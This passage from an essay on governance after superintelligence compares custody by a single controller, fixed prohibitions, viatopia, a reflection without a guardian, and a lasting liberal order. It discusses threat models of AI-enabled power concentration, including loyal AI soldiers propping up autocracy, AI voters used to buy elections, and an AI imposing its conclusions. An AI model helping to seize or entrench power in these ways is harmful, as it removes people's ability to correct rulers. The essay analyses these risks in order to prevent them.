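The power to dismiss a controller can also slow moral learning. A controller that needs public approval may stop protecting people with unpopular ideas, and the first abolitionists were unpopular in many places. The rules could allow dismissal only for specific offences, such as silencing critics or missing a deadline, so that a controller couldn't lose its position for letting someone make an offensive argument.

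### Fixing a few prohibitions

A few permanent prohibitions mainly limit the damage if custody fails, whereas the other arrangements try to make failure less likely. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that some stability may be necessary to stop people from locking in bad values later. A permanent ban on torture and a rule that nobody may retrain the enforcement systems alone both serve this purpose.

These prohibitions do little to hinder learning if people have nothing important to discover by breaking them. Nobody needs to torture anyone, for instance, to find out whether torture is wrong. People may still learn a great deal about which AI systems deserve rights or who should own other star systems, and MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are especially suitable for both questions. For example, a treaty could forbid anyone to claim resources outside the solar system without international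 agreement. It could also take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

If the definition of torture stays open to correction, a corrupt controller could define its victims as incapable of suffering. Requiring several custodians to agree to any change would make this harder, but would also slow honest corrections.

A prohibition also needs inspectors, and a controller could use those inspectors to enforce other doctrines. The founders could reduce this risk by putting the inspectors under a different custodian from the one who commands the armed forces, and by allowing searches only for specific violations. A few prohibitions are probably most useful within a divided system like this, because if one controller both wrote and enforced them, they would be only as reliable as that controller.

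### Viatopia

Founders could also try to do without a controller. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a society that is on track for a near-best future, even if it doesn't yet know what that future looks like. He compares it to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route.

A note in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer.

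MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, a wide range of possible futures, and debates that better arguments tend to win. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these conditions. He considers the long reflection one proposal for a viatopia, and thinks the reflection might not take long if superintelligence makes it easy.

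Viatopia is thus a goal that many arrangements could meet. One he mentions is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, people are free to leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest. Custody by one actor could also qualify if it were safe enough. In the stopping model, with failure worth 0.05, the best plan's expected value was above the threshold (0.74) at a yearly risk of 0.1% but below it (0.45) at 0.5%.

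The concept can help people compare arrangements, but it leaves open who should enforce the stability that MacAskill's list requires. Giving that role to a single powerful actor would bring back all the dangers of custody.

### A reflection with no single guardian

Ord wanted a reflection without a formal structure, and Dai wants nobody to have the power to derail humanity's progress permanently. In a world with many powers, each could think about its values while its AI systems protected its property and interests. Nobody would need to win a competition before starting to reflect.

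Commenters on the forum post *decoupling deliberation from competition* disagree about whether people can safely separate the two. The hopeful view is that a few groups might reason their way into a disaster, and competition would remove them. Pessimists think almost every group would go wrong, and that humanity progresses only because competition keeps removing the failures. One commenter sees little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread if people had secure property and a high quality of life. If the pessimists are right, a peaceful reflection would be dangerous with or without a controller, though having many groups would make it less likely that all failed in the same way.

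The main weakness is that somebody might break the agreement. Suppose 20 powers each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of trying to settle the galaxy or build a forbidden weapon. The combined risk is about 2% a year, so the chance of getting through 100 years without an attempt is about 14%. If the others could stop 95% of these attempts, the risk of a successful one would fall to about 0.1% a year, and the reflection would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

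A reflection without a guardian depends on whether many powers can watch and restrain each other. They may not be able to if attack is much easier than defence, or if one successful launch is enough to claim the galaxy. If they can detect preparations for an attack or launch early and act together, this arrangement may be safer than a single controller, because no one power could turn the enforcement system against everyone else.

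### A lasting liberal order

Goldstein and Salib want markets and democratic government to continue into the far future, even after people have settled much of space. They think liberal institutions would need reform but are still the best way to find good outcomes that nobody could have planned. They argue that Marx correctly saw that industrialisation concentrated wealth and power, but didn't foresee that markets and democratic governments would respond with rising wages and welfare states.

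Goldstein and Salib worry that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in theory but could become illiberal in practice. For viatopia, they imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power and end democracy. The group would have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the possible maximum, while a liberal society would be certain to achieve 45%. The coup is worth 10% in expectation and the liberal plan 45%, but only the coup offers any chance of a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which plan is better under MacAskill's concept.

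Goldstein and Salib object that economic growth would transform society during a long reflection. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A reflection meant to prepare people for such changes would first have to prevent them, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. Goldstein and Salib also consider whether ordinary debate in liberal societies already is the long reflection, but in that case they don't see what new process its supporters are proposing.

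A superintelligent AI might complete the reflection in an hour, but its conclusions could be very different from what most people believe. Forcing people to accept them would be illiberal. The AI could instead argue for its conclusions like anyone else, but Goldstein and Salib suspect it might persuade few people.

The coup example is the easier charge to answer. The definition of viatopia classifies societies and doesn't require anyone to maximise the chance of reaching one, so a person who cares about expected value should choose the liberal plan. In the same notes, Forethought allows for the view that a future can't be near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about. MacAskill also strongly favours distributing power, and Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists the creation of a world government among the events he fears could lock in values. But he also calls viatopia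 a "north star", and people who aim for a threshold may be tempted to gamble to reach it.

The objection about growth is weaker against Ord's version of the long reflection, which would let most growth continue. But a long delay to superintelligence would still be a severe restriction.

A stronger reply is that delaying a few irreversible acts would protect the ability to correct errors, which is one of the best reasons to want a liberal order. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies, but that doesn't protect against mistakes nobody can reverse. They would allocate space through property rights, possibly by letting the first arrivals keep what they claim, and they expect trade to move resources to better uses. They point out that Standard Oil doesn't dominate today's markets despite its enormous early lead. But the US government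 broke up Standard Oil, whereas a future government may have no power over a settlement a thousand light years away.

Goldstein and Salib accept that a liberal order needs some entrenched rules. People could cheaply create AI voters that share their politics, so a rich person might effectively buy an election. They suggest limiting AI systems' share of the vote or how fast they can reproduce, and preventing ordinary majorities from changing many such rules. Goldstein and Salib therefore disagree with supporters of a modest long reflection mainly about which few things to restrict, and for how long.

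*AGI and Lock-in* makes a stronger case about the danger of a single controller. It acknowledges that no institution has ever had the dominance it assumes. In its view, the most important question about lock-in is how such an institution could arise, and elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent that.

Leaders who need the support of half the electorate have a reason to provide roads, schools and other things that benefit everyone, because bribing that many people would cost too much. Advanced AI could weaken these protections. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast episode about the paper, acknowledges that if AI officials and soldiers were loyal, a ruler might not need human supporters, which could make autocracy more competitive. Goldstein and Salib reply in the paper that AI systems may have their own goals and bargain with the ruler, but this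 wouldn't help if the systems were loyal.

A liberal order is better at preventing a controller from arising than at restraining one that already has loyal AI systems. A controller persuaded by the liberal case could distribute its power immediately instead of holding it for centuries until the reflection finishes. But the new holders might then race each other to settle space. Before giving up its power, the controller would therefore need to persuade them to agree to a few prohibitions and give them the means to enforce these on one another.
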